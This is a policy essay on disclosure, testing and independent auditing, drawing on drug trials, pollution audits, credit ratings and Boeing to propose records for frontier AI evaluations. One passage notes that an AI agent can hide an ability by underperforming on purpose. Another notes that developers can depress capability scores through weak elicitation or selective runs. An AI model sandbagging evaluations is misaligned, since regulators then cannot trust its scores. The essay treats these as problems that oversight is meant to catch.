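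A column on the economic policy site VoxEU concludes from the laboratory experiment that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a firm doesn't disclose information. Regulators are better placed than shoppers and cinemagoers to interpret this silence because they deal with the same firms repeatedly, which should give them the kind of feedback that made guessers more suspicious. They can also write down in advance what they will assume about a missing result.

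### When a firm can tell some lies but not others

Unraveling assumes that a firm can hide evidence but not falsify it. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, study the more general case in which the claims a firm can make depend on the truth. Partial verifiability often restricts claims in only one direction. In an example from *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014), workers can claim to be slower than they are but not faster.

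*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. An agent can hide an ability by underperforming on purpose, but it may not be able to fake an ability it lacks. A developer's report that its model can plan a cyberattack should therefore be much more convincing to a regulator than a report that it can't.

Partial verifiability can also change which rule works best. The revelation principle, which lets a regulator consider only schemes in which firms tell the truth, may fail when firms can tell only some lies. Suppose factories emit 90, 100 or 110 tonnes of a pollutant, and each can understate its emissions by up to 10 tonnes without an inspector noticing. The regulator wants to close only the factories that emit 110. If it lets every factory that reports 100 or less stay open, a factory that emits 110 will report 100 and stay open. If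 it lets only those that report 90 stay open, a factory that emits 100 will report 90 and stay open, while one that emits 110 can report no less than 100 and will close. The second rule closes the right factories, but it depends on the factories that emit 100 lying, and no rule under which every factory reports honestly could achieve the same result.

*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) gives the condition under which the revelation principle holds in a setting like this one. If a type A firm can pass as type B, and a type B firm can pass as type C, then a type A firm must also be able to pass as type C. The factories don't meet this condition. It usually holds when firms can hide evidence but not fabricate it, because a firm that can leave out one bad result can leave out another. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020)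 studies this kind of evidence and finds that it satisfies Green and Laffont's version of the condition.

An AI developer may be more like the factory. It might be able to lower its dangerous-capability score by a few points through half-hearted elicitation without making an expert suspicious. A regulator that expects this could set its limit a few points below the score that worries it. But then an honest developer with a borderline model would fail, while a less honest one with the same model would pass.

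### Choosing not to know

Firms usually decide whether to run a test, although the discussion so far has assumed that they lack evidence only by chance. A duty to disclose the results can make them less willing to test. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed this effect in 1985. Dranove and Jin illustrate it with a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish the findings.

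In the release example, suppose the developer must disclose any test result and does not yet know whether its model is safe, which a $5 million test would reveal. If it tests, it has an 80% chance of being allowed to release the model, so it expects to make $75 million ($80 million minus the cost of the test). If it never tests, the regulator knows only that 80% of models are safe and approves the release, so the developer gets $100 million. Society is worse off without the test, because an untested model is worth $40 million on average, compared with $75 million for a tested one.

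Heavier penalties for hiding a known danger do not solve this and may make it worse. Suppose testing also helps the developer make product improvements worth $15 million to it. If it could safely hide a bad result, it would test and expect 100 + 15 − 5 = $110 million. If penalties force it to disclose a bad result, it expects 80 + 15 − 5 = $90 million from testing. It would do better to skip the test and take the $100 million, so the penalty would prevent concealment only by deterring the test.

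The table leaves out that extra $15 million and compares four rules.

| Rule | Developer's expected profit if it never tests | If it tests | Resulting value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose any result; untested models may be released | $100 million | $75 million | $40 million |
| The same, and the developer pays for all harm | $40 million | $75 million | $75 million |
| The same, but the developer can pay only $60 million | $88 million | $75 million | $40 million |
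| No result, no release | $0 | $75 million | $75 million |

Full liability gives the developer a reason to test its model, because an untested model might cost it $300 million. That reason disappears when the harm the developer could cause is much greater than the amount it could lose.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find that a disclosure duty could be worse than none, because firms test more when they may withhold bad results. A numerical version of their model shows why. Suppose a gadget costs nothing to make and causes its buyer either no harm or $40 of harm, with equal probability. At a price of $p, the firm sells 100 − p − h thousand units, where h is the harm in dollars that buyers expect. The firm earns $2.5 million if buyers know the gadget is harmless, $0.9 million if they know it is harmful, and $1.6 million if they know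 only the average.

Under a disclosure duty, a firm that tests earns an average of $1.7 million and an untested firm earns $1.6 million, so the test is worth $100,000. Buyers don't take silence as a sign of harm, because a firm with results would have had to publish them. Without the duty, buyers who expect firms to test assume that a silent firm's gadget is harmful. An untested firm then earns $0.9 million, and the test is worth $800,000.

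The test's information is worth $150,000 to society, because it leads people to buy more of the harmless gadgets and fewer of the harmful ones. If the test costs $120,000, firms run it only when disclosure is voluntary, so voluntary disclosure is better. If it costs $200,000, firms without a disclosure duty still run it, even though it costs more than the information is worth to society. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) found, in an earlier model, that this kind of overspending made it desirable to require sellers to disclose.

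The case for voluntary disclosure depends on buyers punishing a firm's silence because they would suffer the harm themselves. That case is weak for frontier AI. Most victims of a cyberattack are not customers of the company whose model assisted it, so the danger may have little effect on what customers will pay.

Polinsky and Shavell note that a disclosure duty would have no drawback if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. For example, US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic.

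Firms may also prefer tests that reveal little. *Test Design* concludes that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. An AI developer that reports only that its model stayed below a danger threshold is giving a pass/fail result, so readers cannot tell how far below the threshold the model was.

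### Late and missing reports on AI models

Frontier developers usually release each major model with a report on its abilities and safety tests, called a *model card* or *system card*. In 2025, several of these reports came out late or not at all.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it had planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a transparency promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. It had by then disclosed that the model had passed its early-warning threshold for assistance with cyberattacks, though not the critical level, but the first users did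 not have that information.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report. xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The company published a model card about six weeks after the release.

These silences warranted different conclusions. Google and xAI had said that test results existed, so withholding them was a reason for suspicion, although a rushed launch could explain the delay as well as a bad result could. With GPT-4.1, outsiders could not be sure which tests OpenAI had run. A firm with bad results can most easily conceal them when outsiders cannot tell it from a firm with no results.

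A developer can fail to test for a problem without intending to, as another OpenAI release that April shows. An update to GPT-4o made the model so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI acknowledged that some of its testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had no launch test for excessive flattery.

Stanford's AI Index found that developers still left most safety benchmarks blank in 2026. A blank does not prove that a developer ignored the danger, because developers also run their own tests. But it prevents comparison, and a developer that chooses its own tests can choose ones on which its model does well.

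The law has become stricter about timing. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, by the time they release a new frontier model. A three-week delay in publishing would now break the law if the model were covered. However, the assessments are those set out in the developer's own safety framework, so a company that commits to fewer tests has fewer results to publish. In Europe, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the AI Office a report by the time they put a model on the market. They can take up to 15 more working days if they act in good faith and submit an interim report.

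### What "no result, no release" would require

In California, a developer that publishes nothing risks a fine but may keep selling its model in the meantime. If publishing were instead a condition of release, the developer in the example would have a reason to test as long as the test cost it less than $80 million.

The regulator would have to specify the tests, including which checkpoint to test and how to elicit its capabilities, or a developer could satisfy the rule with an easy test. It would also have to treat a missing, late or heavily redacted result as a failure, and provide a confidential route for details too dangerous to publish.

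A rule about release would need a definition of "release" that companies could not avoid by relabelling. Under SB 53, giving outsiders access to a model does not count as release if the main purpose is for them to help develop or evaluate it. A developer might try to use this exception by calling a version "experimental", though that would be hard to defend if millions of people were using the model. The rule would also do nothing about a dangerous model that the company uses only internally.

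Some dangers have no accepted test. For these, the regulator would have to either block every model until someone invents a test or let models through without a result. Even a good test is wasteful if it costs more than $40 million, which is what knowing a model's type is worth in the example.

When outside assessments are voluntary, a developer can bargain for less disclosure by threatening to refuse. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes options for publishing what assessors find inside a company, from nothing to a detailed report. Developers may be more willing to take part if assessors publish nothing, but the public then cannot judge the review and puts no pressure on the company to fix the problems it found. One compromise gives the developer a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while the assessors keep editorial control. Requiring an assessment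 before release would weaken the developer's bargaining position, because a developer that refused could not release its model.

A rule that blocks models with missing test results works only if developers believe the regulator will enforce it, as with a promise of random audits. An untested model is worth approving on average, so an official who judges each case on its merits will approve it, and developers who expect this will not test. The legislature can prevent this by writing the rule into law and giving the agency no power to waive it, but the rule will then occasionally block a useful model whose developer had a good reason for the missing result.

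## Access to the underlying data: the case of drug trials

Drug regulators already apply a version of "no result, no release". Since 1962, companies have had to give the FDA trial evidence that a new drug works before selling it in the United States. The FDA also collects much more than the results, starting before the trial begins.

The company first files a *protocol*, the plan for the trial. It states which patients can take part, what dose they will get, and the main measure of success, called the primary endpoint. After the trial, the company submits a full study report, which can run to thousands of pages. It also submits *patient-level data*, the measurements for each patient, in electronic files that FDA staff can analyse themselves. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trial and compare the files with patients' medical charts.

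The agency needs patient-level data because an accurate summary can mislead. Suppose 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo. On the drug, 60 improve, 20 do not, and 20 drop out because of side effects. On the placebo, 55 improve, 40 do not, and 5 drop out. Among patients who finished the trial, 75% improved on the drug and 58% on the placebo. Among all patients who started, the figures are 60% and 55%. Both comparisons are correct, but the first makes a weak drug look good. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes a review that found that published antidepressant trials mostly left out dropouts, although regulators require companies to include them.

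The labels companies give to adverse events can hide harm in the same way. Companies had recorded suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts under headings such as "emotional lability" or "treatment failure". In 2004, the FDA had specialists at Columbia University reclassify these events in antidepressant trials involving children and teenagers, working from case descriptions that did not reveal who had taken the drug. About 4% of patients on the drugs had shown suicidal thinking or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, a difference nobody could have worked out from the companies' summary tables. The FDA ordered the drugs to carry its most prominent warning.

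### Europe's reliance on study reports

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, works mainly from companies' summaries and study reports. If companies send data on individual patients, they usually send PDF listings, which are hard to analyse, according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. European regulators can already request electronic files but do not receive them routinely.

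In September 2022, EMA began a pilot in which companies could voluntarily submit these files. EMA originally planned to include about ten applications over two to three years, according to *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (Psarelli, 2025), and a presentation by Klinglmueller (2024) lists nine by November 2024. EMA has extended the pilot until further notice and describes it as successful in a planning document. Under the European Commission's proposal for reforming EU drug law, companies would submit the files with every initial application.

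The pilot is stronger evidence that European regulators can handle the files than that the files expose misreporting. EMA mainly hoped to ask companies fewer questions, decide faster and target inspections better, and it judged the early results partly from a survey of participants. Participation was also voluntary, and a company with something to hide would be unlikely to take part.

### What companies told doctors and investors

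To win approval for a drug, a company has to report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA, so researchers can use the FDA's files to find out what the company left out elsewhere. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, did this with colleagues in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They searched medical journals for each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which involved 12,564 patients.

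| FDA's conclusion | Trials | Published with the same conclusion | Published as positive despite the FDA's conclusion | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | none | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared to succeed. The FDA's files showed success in 38 of 74 trials (51%). The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so publication inflated it by about a third.

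Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants, with 30 trials and 13,747 patients. By their count, journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones, or 47%, up from 11% for the older drugs. They estimated that the inflation of effect sizes had halved to 0.05 standard deviations, and it disappeared when they counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

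They credit much of the improvement to new rules. In 2005, medical journals began to require that trials be registered in advance, and a 2007 US law required companies to register many trials and post the results publicly. But lawsuits and bad publicity had also made hiding trials riskier. The newer sample is also small, and five of the eight trials that journals did not report accurately concerned one drug, vilazodone.

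Vilazodone also shows why a regulator needs a complete list of trials. The FDA approved it in 2011 after two of seven trials succeeded. The FDA knew about all seven, but only the two successes appeared in journals, so doctors who knew only of those two would have thought the evidence much stronger than it was. A useless drug with a 2.5% chance of success in each trial has about a 1.2% chance of succeeding at least twice in seven attempts, which is 19 times its chance of succeeding in two out of two. This calculation is only a rough guide because the vilazodone trials differed in dose and design.

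Companies have been even less open about rejections. When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it explains why in a *complete response letter*, which it traditionally kept confidential. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of these letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 separate statements, of which only 93 (14%) appeared in the press releases. The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters.

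The 14% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because press releases are short and the count weights minor and serious complaints equally. But some omissions are harder to excuse. The FDA asked for a new trial in 32 letters, and 13 of the companies did not mention the request. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, and only one of those companies disclosed this.

The FDA cited this study in July 2025 when it published more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved. That September, it posted another 89, for pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to release new letters promptly. In *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026), the law firm Debevoise advises drug companies to assume that the letters will become public, since investors and enforcement agencies can now compare what a company said with what the FDA wrote.

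The FDA stopped publishing complete response letters in April 2026, after an unnamed drug company complained that the agency had failed to remove confidential information. It released 14 more letters in July, according to Fierce Biotech (2026). By then the government was planning a rule to give the practice a firmer legal basis. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) reports a proposal to borrow EMA's approach, in which companies must justify each deletion they want and the agency has the final say. That seems a sensible answer to the complaint about trade secrets, and it would also suit AI test reports.

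### Tamiflu and the limits of reanalysis

Outsiders had to fight for the records on Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments stockpiled for a pandemic. Britain spent £424 million on it and the United States more than $1 billion. They bought it partly because a 2003 analysis, sponsored by the manufacturer Roche, found that the drug reduced serious complications. Only two of the ten trials in that analysis had appeared in medical journals.

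In 2009, researchers at Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, asked for the rest of the trial data on Tamiflu, Roche's flu drug. It took them more than four years to get full study reports from Roche and the European Medicines Agency. Their 2014 review found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, but found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. The FDA had received the trial data years earlier and had never let Roche claim that the drug prevented serious complications.

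The reanalysis did not end the dispute. In 2015, Joanna Dobson and colleagues used patient-level data from Roche and found that 0.6% of patients on Tamiflu went to hospital, compared with 1.7% on placebo. They counted only patients with confirmed influenza, whereas the Cochrane review counted everyone treated for flu-like symptoms. A foundation that had received money from Roche paid for Dobson's study, but both choices are reasonable. Doctors usually prescribe the drug before they have a test result, which favours counting everyone, but a drug that attacks the flu virus can be expected to help only people who have it. Access to the data let both sides see where they disagreed. A plan that fixed the relevant group of patients in advance would have made it harder for either side to choose the group that suited it.

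### A duty to publish that nobody enforces

The 2007 law requires companies and researchers to post the results of many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, normally within a year of completion. The FDA can fine them up to $10,000 a day if they don't. An internal FDA analysis (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials the law very probably covered had no posted results. The figure from an independent tracker is 21.5%.

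FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 preliminary warnings from the FDA since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that the agency sent two more notices in October 2026. The FDA has never imposed a fine, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results* (2026). Turner and colleagues estimate that it could have collected over $5 billion in fines by 2022.

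TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, blames the wording of the law, which makes FDA staff search the files on each trial to establish whether it is covered. In March 2026, the agency tried an easier approach and sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. TranspariMED expects this to bring in hundreds of missing results, because similar reminders have worked in Europe. Christopher Morten, a law professor who had petitioned the FDA to impose fines, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive".

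A company that withholds a trial from its application for approval risks losing the right to sell the drug, while one that leaves a trial off the public register has so far risked only a letter. The comparison is imperfect because universities, which had no drug to sell, ran many of the missing trials. The maximum fine of $3.65 million a year ought to be large enough to influence universities too, but no one seems to expect to pay it.

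### When the data are false

Reanalysis works only if the data are real. In 2013, the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay a total of $500 million. Among other things, it had given the FDA false dates for tests of how well its drugs kept over time, and had run some tests within days of each other when they should have been months apart. A statistician looking at the submitted figures would have seen a normal series of results. The FDA learned of the fraud from Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy employee who contacted the agency in 2005.

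Contract laboratories can deceive the drug company as well as the regulator. Cetero Research, in Houston, tested whether generic drugs reached patients' blood in the same amounts as the originals. The FDA announced in 2011 that Cetero's records credited technicians with laboratory work on about 1,900 occasions when they had not been in the building. Companies that had relied on the laboratory had to repeat or recheck their tests.

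Site inspections can catch this kind of fraud, but they are rare. The inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. If five sites out of 100 invent their data and the FDA inspects three at random, it has only a 14% chance of visiting any of the five. In practice, the FDA does better than chance because it favours sites with many patients or unusual results, but it has little reason to visit a site that invents unremarkable data.

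The FDA's main tool against firms it catches cheating is its power to suspend review of their applications under its *Application Integrity Policy*. The FDA adopted the policy after a scandal in which generic drug makers bribed its staff. One of the companies, Vitarine, had tested the brand-name drug in place of its own copy.

The FDA can invoke the policy when it finds a pattern of false or unreliable submissions that makes it doubt a firm's other data. It then works out which of the firm's data it can still trust. Before the FDA resumes its reviews, the firm must cooperate with the investigation, identify the people responsible and remove them from work on its applications. It must also hire outside experts to check its earlier submissions, and correct or withdraw the unreliable ones.

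The policy reverses the usual burden of proof, so the firm has to show that its applications from the site are sound, and the agency does not have to show that every one is false. The suspension can also delay the products of colleagues and business partners, which gives them a reason to care about one person's fraud. But someone has to discover the pattern first, and the FDA did not apply the policy to Ranbaxy until more than three years after Thakur's warning.

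### What makes access work

Approval before sale gives companies a reason to hand over complete records quickly, because any delay caused by missing ones costs them money.

Fixing the plan in advance limits what a company can do with disappointing results. One journal article pooled two failed trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, handled dropouts by a different method from the main analysis, and reported a positive result. The FDA judged each trial on its original endpoint and classed both as negative. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin published a comparison of 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome, 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 afterwards. Better routine care may explain part of the drop, because it leaves less room for a new treatment to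 help.

Standard formats and endpoints let regulators compare products. Most antidepressant trials measure depression on one of a few established scales, so a reviewer knows what a three-point improvement means. The FDA has also required standard electronic formats for new trials since December 2016, so its staff can reuse software. EMA's PDF listings contain much of the same information but take far more work to analyse.

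Finally, the regulator needs staff who can analyze the data. The FDA assigns doctors, statisticians and other specialists to each application, and companies help pay for them through a fee of more than $4 million for an application with clinical data. Without such staff, patient-level data would go unread, and a company could safely assume that nobody would check its summary.

### The same records for an AI evaluation

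Each record that a drug regulator collects has a plausible counterpart in the evaluation of an AI model.

| Drug trial | AI evaluation | What the record would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol filed before the trial | Registered evaluation plan | Tests or pass marks changed after a bad result |
| List of every trial | List of every test run, including abandoned ones | Repeated attempts to get a better score |
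| Patient-level data | Complete transcripts, with scores for each attempt | Refusals, broken tools and grading errors |
| Record of doses given | Elicitation log | A weak effort to bring out the model's abilities |
| Batch number of the drug | Identified checkpoint and safeguards | A difference between the tested and released versions |
| Inspection of hospital records | Repeat of a random sample of tests | Invented or altered transcripts |

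A *registered evaluation plan* would name the tasks, the checkpoint (or the rule for choosing it), the effort to spend on elicitation, the number of runs, the scoring method and the score that would trigger extra safeguards. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model can solve at least 50% of a class of hacking tasks. The score of a model that can solve exactly half will vary from run to run. If the developer runs the test ten times, each with 100 randomly chosen tasks, the lowest score will be about 42% on average. If the developer reports only that run, the model will appear comfortably below the limit. A plan that specifies one run, or requires all ten to count, prevents this.

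Drug companies sometimes need to change a trial plan partway through, and they do so with dated amendments, which let a reviewer see whether the change came before or after the results. AI developers could do the same. They could fairly object to a fixed plan, because AI testing changes quickly and a team may discover halfway through that its questions are too easy or that a new prompting technique works much better. They could also run exploratory tests as long as they logged them.

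Private rehearsals, which let a developer get around entry fees, are also a more serious problem for registered plans. A drug company cannot easily hide a trial, because hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients know about it, but an AI developer can run an evaluation overnight on its own computers and register the plan afterwards. Records of computer use might reveal very large tests, but a small one would be hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

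*Complete transcripts* would let a regulator check what a score means. A model might score 20% on a set of hacking tasks because it lacks the skill, because it refused most of the requests, or because the test server kept crashing. A reviewer can often tell which by reading the transcripts. A regulator can also regrade the answers, much as the Columbia specialists reclassified suicidal events.

Reading every transcript would take too long, but a small random sample will usually reveal common faults. If a broken tool spoiled 2% of the attempts, a random sample of 200 transcripts has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If the model did something alarming in one attempt out of 10,000, the same sample has only a 2% chance of including it. To find such rare events, the regulator would need software to search the full set, which is a reason to demand all the transcripts even if people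 will read very few.

An *elicitation log* would record the prompts the testers tried, the tools they gave the model, any further training, the computing power used for each answer, and the score after each change. Without it, a low score is as hard to interpret as a report of few side effects from a trial that does not state the dose. The log would also indicate whether the testers stopped too early. If the score rose from 20% to 31% to 40% with each doubling of effort, more work would probably have raised it further. Scores of 38%, 40% and 40% would suggest they had nearly reached the limit of that method, though a different method might still do better.

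To *identify the checkpoint*, a developer could give the regulator a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's file. Changing even one number in the file changes the code, so the regulator could tell whether the tested and released files were identical. The files would often differ, because developers may compress a model or train it further before release. The developer would then have to list the changes and repeat some of the tests. It would also have to record the filters and instructions around the model, which the hash does not cover. A matching hash would not prove that the developer is using that file to answer customers.

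Transcripts of AI tests are easier to forge than patients' charts, but the tests are much easier to repeat than drug trials. A hospital keeps its own copy of a chart, whereas an AI developer may hold every copy of a transcript and can use its model to write convincing fakes. A regulator cannot recruit another 5,000 patients to check a result, but it can rerun 100 tasks if it has access to the identified checkpoint. Because the answers will vary from run to run, the regulator would compare success rates and look for large gaps. If a developer reported success on 20% of the tasks and the regulator got 45%, chance alone would be very unlikely to explain the gap.

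### Which conditions hold for AI today

The European Union, California and New York let developers release frontier models without a licence, so the Application Integrity Policy would have no applications to suspend there. A government could imitate the policy on a smaller scale by refusing to buy models from a developer that had submitted false test data.

AI developers plan their tests in advance only in outline. In their safety frameworks, they name the dangers they will test for and often the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. They usually decide later which exact tasks to use, which checkpoint to test and how much elicitation to do. Laws in California and New York require developers to publish and follow these frameworks, which is closer to requiring a drug company to publish its general research policy than to requiring a protocol for each trial.

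AI testing has made more progress on common formats than on common endpoints. Inspect, free testing software that the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2024, stores each run in a standard log with the model's messages, tool use and scores. A regulator could require that format or a similar one fairly cheaply. But a regulator who reads in a log that a model solved 40% of some hacking tasks still cannot tell how much damage the model could do, and AI testers have no equivalent of the established depression scales for judging this.

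A few public bodies have staff who could reanalyse the records. The UK institute employs researchers who design and run their own evaluations, though it is not a regulator. The EU's AI Office has regulatory powers and has recruited technical specialists, but it also has to supervise many companies and write guidance. Funding should be the easiest problem to fix. A filing fee of $4 million, roughly what the FDA charges, would pay 20 specialists $200,000 each for a year, and would be small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model.

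## Auditors who are independent of the firm they check

A regulator that lacks the staff to read a firm's records can require the firm to hire a skilled auditor to read them. Private auditors already check company accounts, food safety, timber and carbon offsets. In most of these markets the firm chooses the auditor, pays it and receives its report, so the auditor has a commercial reason to soften bad findings.

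An auditor can belong to a separate company and still depend on the firm it checks. To judge how dependent it is, it helps to know who chooses the auditor, who pays it, who checks its work, who receives its report, and whether the firm can edit the report first.

A firm that chooses its own auditors can mislead a regulator even if every auditor is honest. It can commission several audits and submit only the most favourable, just as it can run a test several times and report only the best result.

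### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on changing these arrangements comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution, and send a report to the plant and the regulator. An audit firm could not keep the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. But plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. That was less than the cost of taking the readings, so auditors were evidently not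 taking all of them.

All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of such a *backcheck* was 20%, but the visits were unannounced.
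- From the start of the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks.

Near the end of the experiment, the same agencies made unannounced visits to a sample of plants still under the old system, so the researchers could compare reports with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than either a violation or a suspiciously clean result. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, which lowered the rate to about 6%. Readings from auditors under the old system were on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the backchecks, and the new system closed between 50% and 70% of that gap. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported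 more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

A separate survey, about six months after the last audit visit, found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest ones had cut back. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these had the most to lose from an accurate report. Honest audits might have had much less effect if the regulator had been unwilling to punish anyone.

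Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only together, so their experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. A regulator that copies only the cheapest part, such as a ban on fees that depend on the result, cannot expect the same improvement.

A simple calculation suggests why the parts may need each other. Suppose an auditor has n equally profitable clients. If it honestly reports a violation, it loses that client and keeps n − 1. If it reports a false pass, it keeps all n unless a backcheck exposes it, in which case it loses its licence and every client. With a backcheck probability of q, lying leaves it with (1 − q) × n clients on average, so honesty pays only if

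q > 1/n.

An auditor with 15 clients will be honest if the chance of a backcheck is above about 7%. An auditor with three clients needs a chance above 33%, and one with a single client has no more to lose by lying than by reporting a violation. Auditors who are assigned at random don't lose work by reporting violations, so any real chance of exposure is enough to keep them honest, unless the plant offers a bribe. But without backchecks, a lazy auditor could still collect the fee and invent the readings.

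In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no government that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, investors bought the ratings. Agencies then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

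The rating agencies switched to charging issuers at different times, so researchers could isolate the effect of who pays. Moody's was charging issuers by the early 1970s, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's before it switched, but not afterwards. Its ratings rose mainly for bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit.

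More recent comparisons have found similar results. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia on companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing securities was more accurate than the team handling new business.

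These biases contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The US government's inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Part of the failure was honest error, since the agencies assumed in their models that house prices would not fall nationwide at once. Agencies paid by investors might have made the same mistake.

Reformers have mostly left the choice of rating agency with the issuer. In 2008, New York's attorney general persuaded the agencies to charge for their initial review of some mortgage securities whether or not they won the job, so they would lose less money by being strict. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to complex securities, much as the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors. The final law required a study instead, and no such board exists.

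Congress went further with company accounts after the energy trader Enron collapsed in 2001. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and can fine them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Congress did not require them to change audit firms periodically, although three former heads of the securities regulator had testified in favour of this. The board's inspectors concluded that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The rate across all audits was probably lower, because inspectors tend to pick risky ones, but 46% is still high for a profession with detailed standards and a century of practice.

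### Boeing's own employees as inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work. The case for delegation is strong. The FAA could not easily hire enough specialists to check every part of a new airliner, Boeing's engineers know its planes best, and flying became much safer over the decades in which the agency relied on company employees.

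These engineers used to report directly to the FAA. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, its managers selected them, paid them and received their findings first, while the FAA supervised the programme as a whole. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS from the FAA, and that Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf had sometimes failed to tell the agency about problems they knew of.

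The worst concealment came from two of Boeing's technical pilots rather than from the delegated inspectors. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that the two had deceived the FAA specialists who decided what training airline pilots needed. Because the specialists did not know that MCAS could operate at low speeds, they left MCAS out of their report. Inspectors with more independence from Boeing might have told the FAA, but only if they had known the facts and realized that the agency did not.

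A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer selects for this work, and penalizes managers who interfere. The FAA also took back the final check of each new 737 MAX before delivery. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing do the check in alternate weeks, which lets the agency regularly compare its own findings with the company's.

### How much an AI audit can establish

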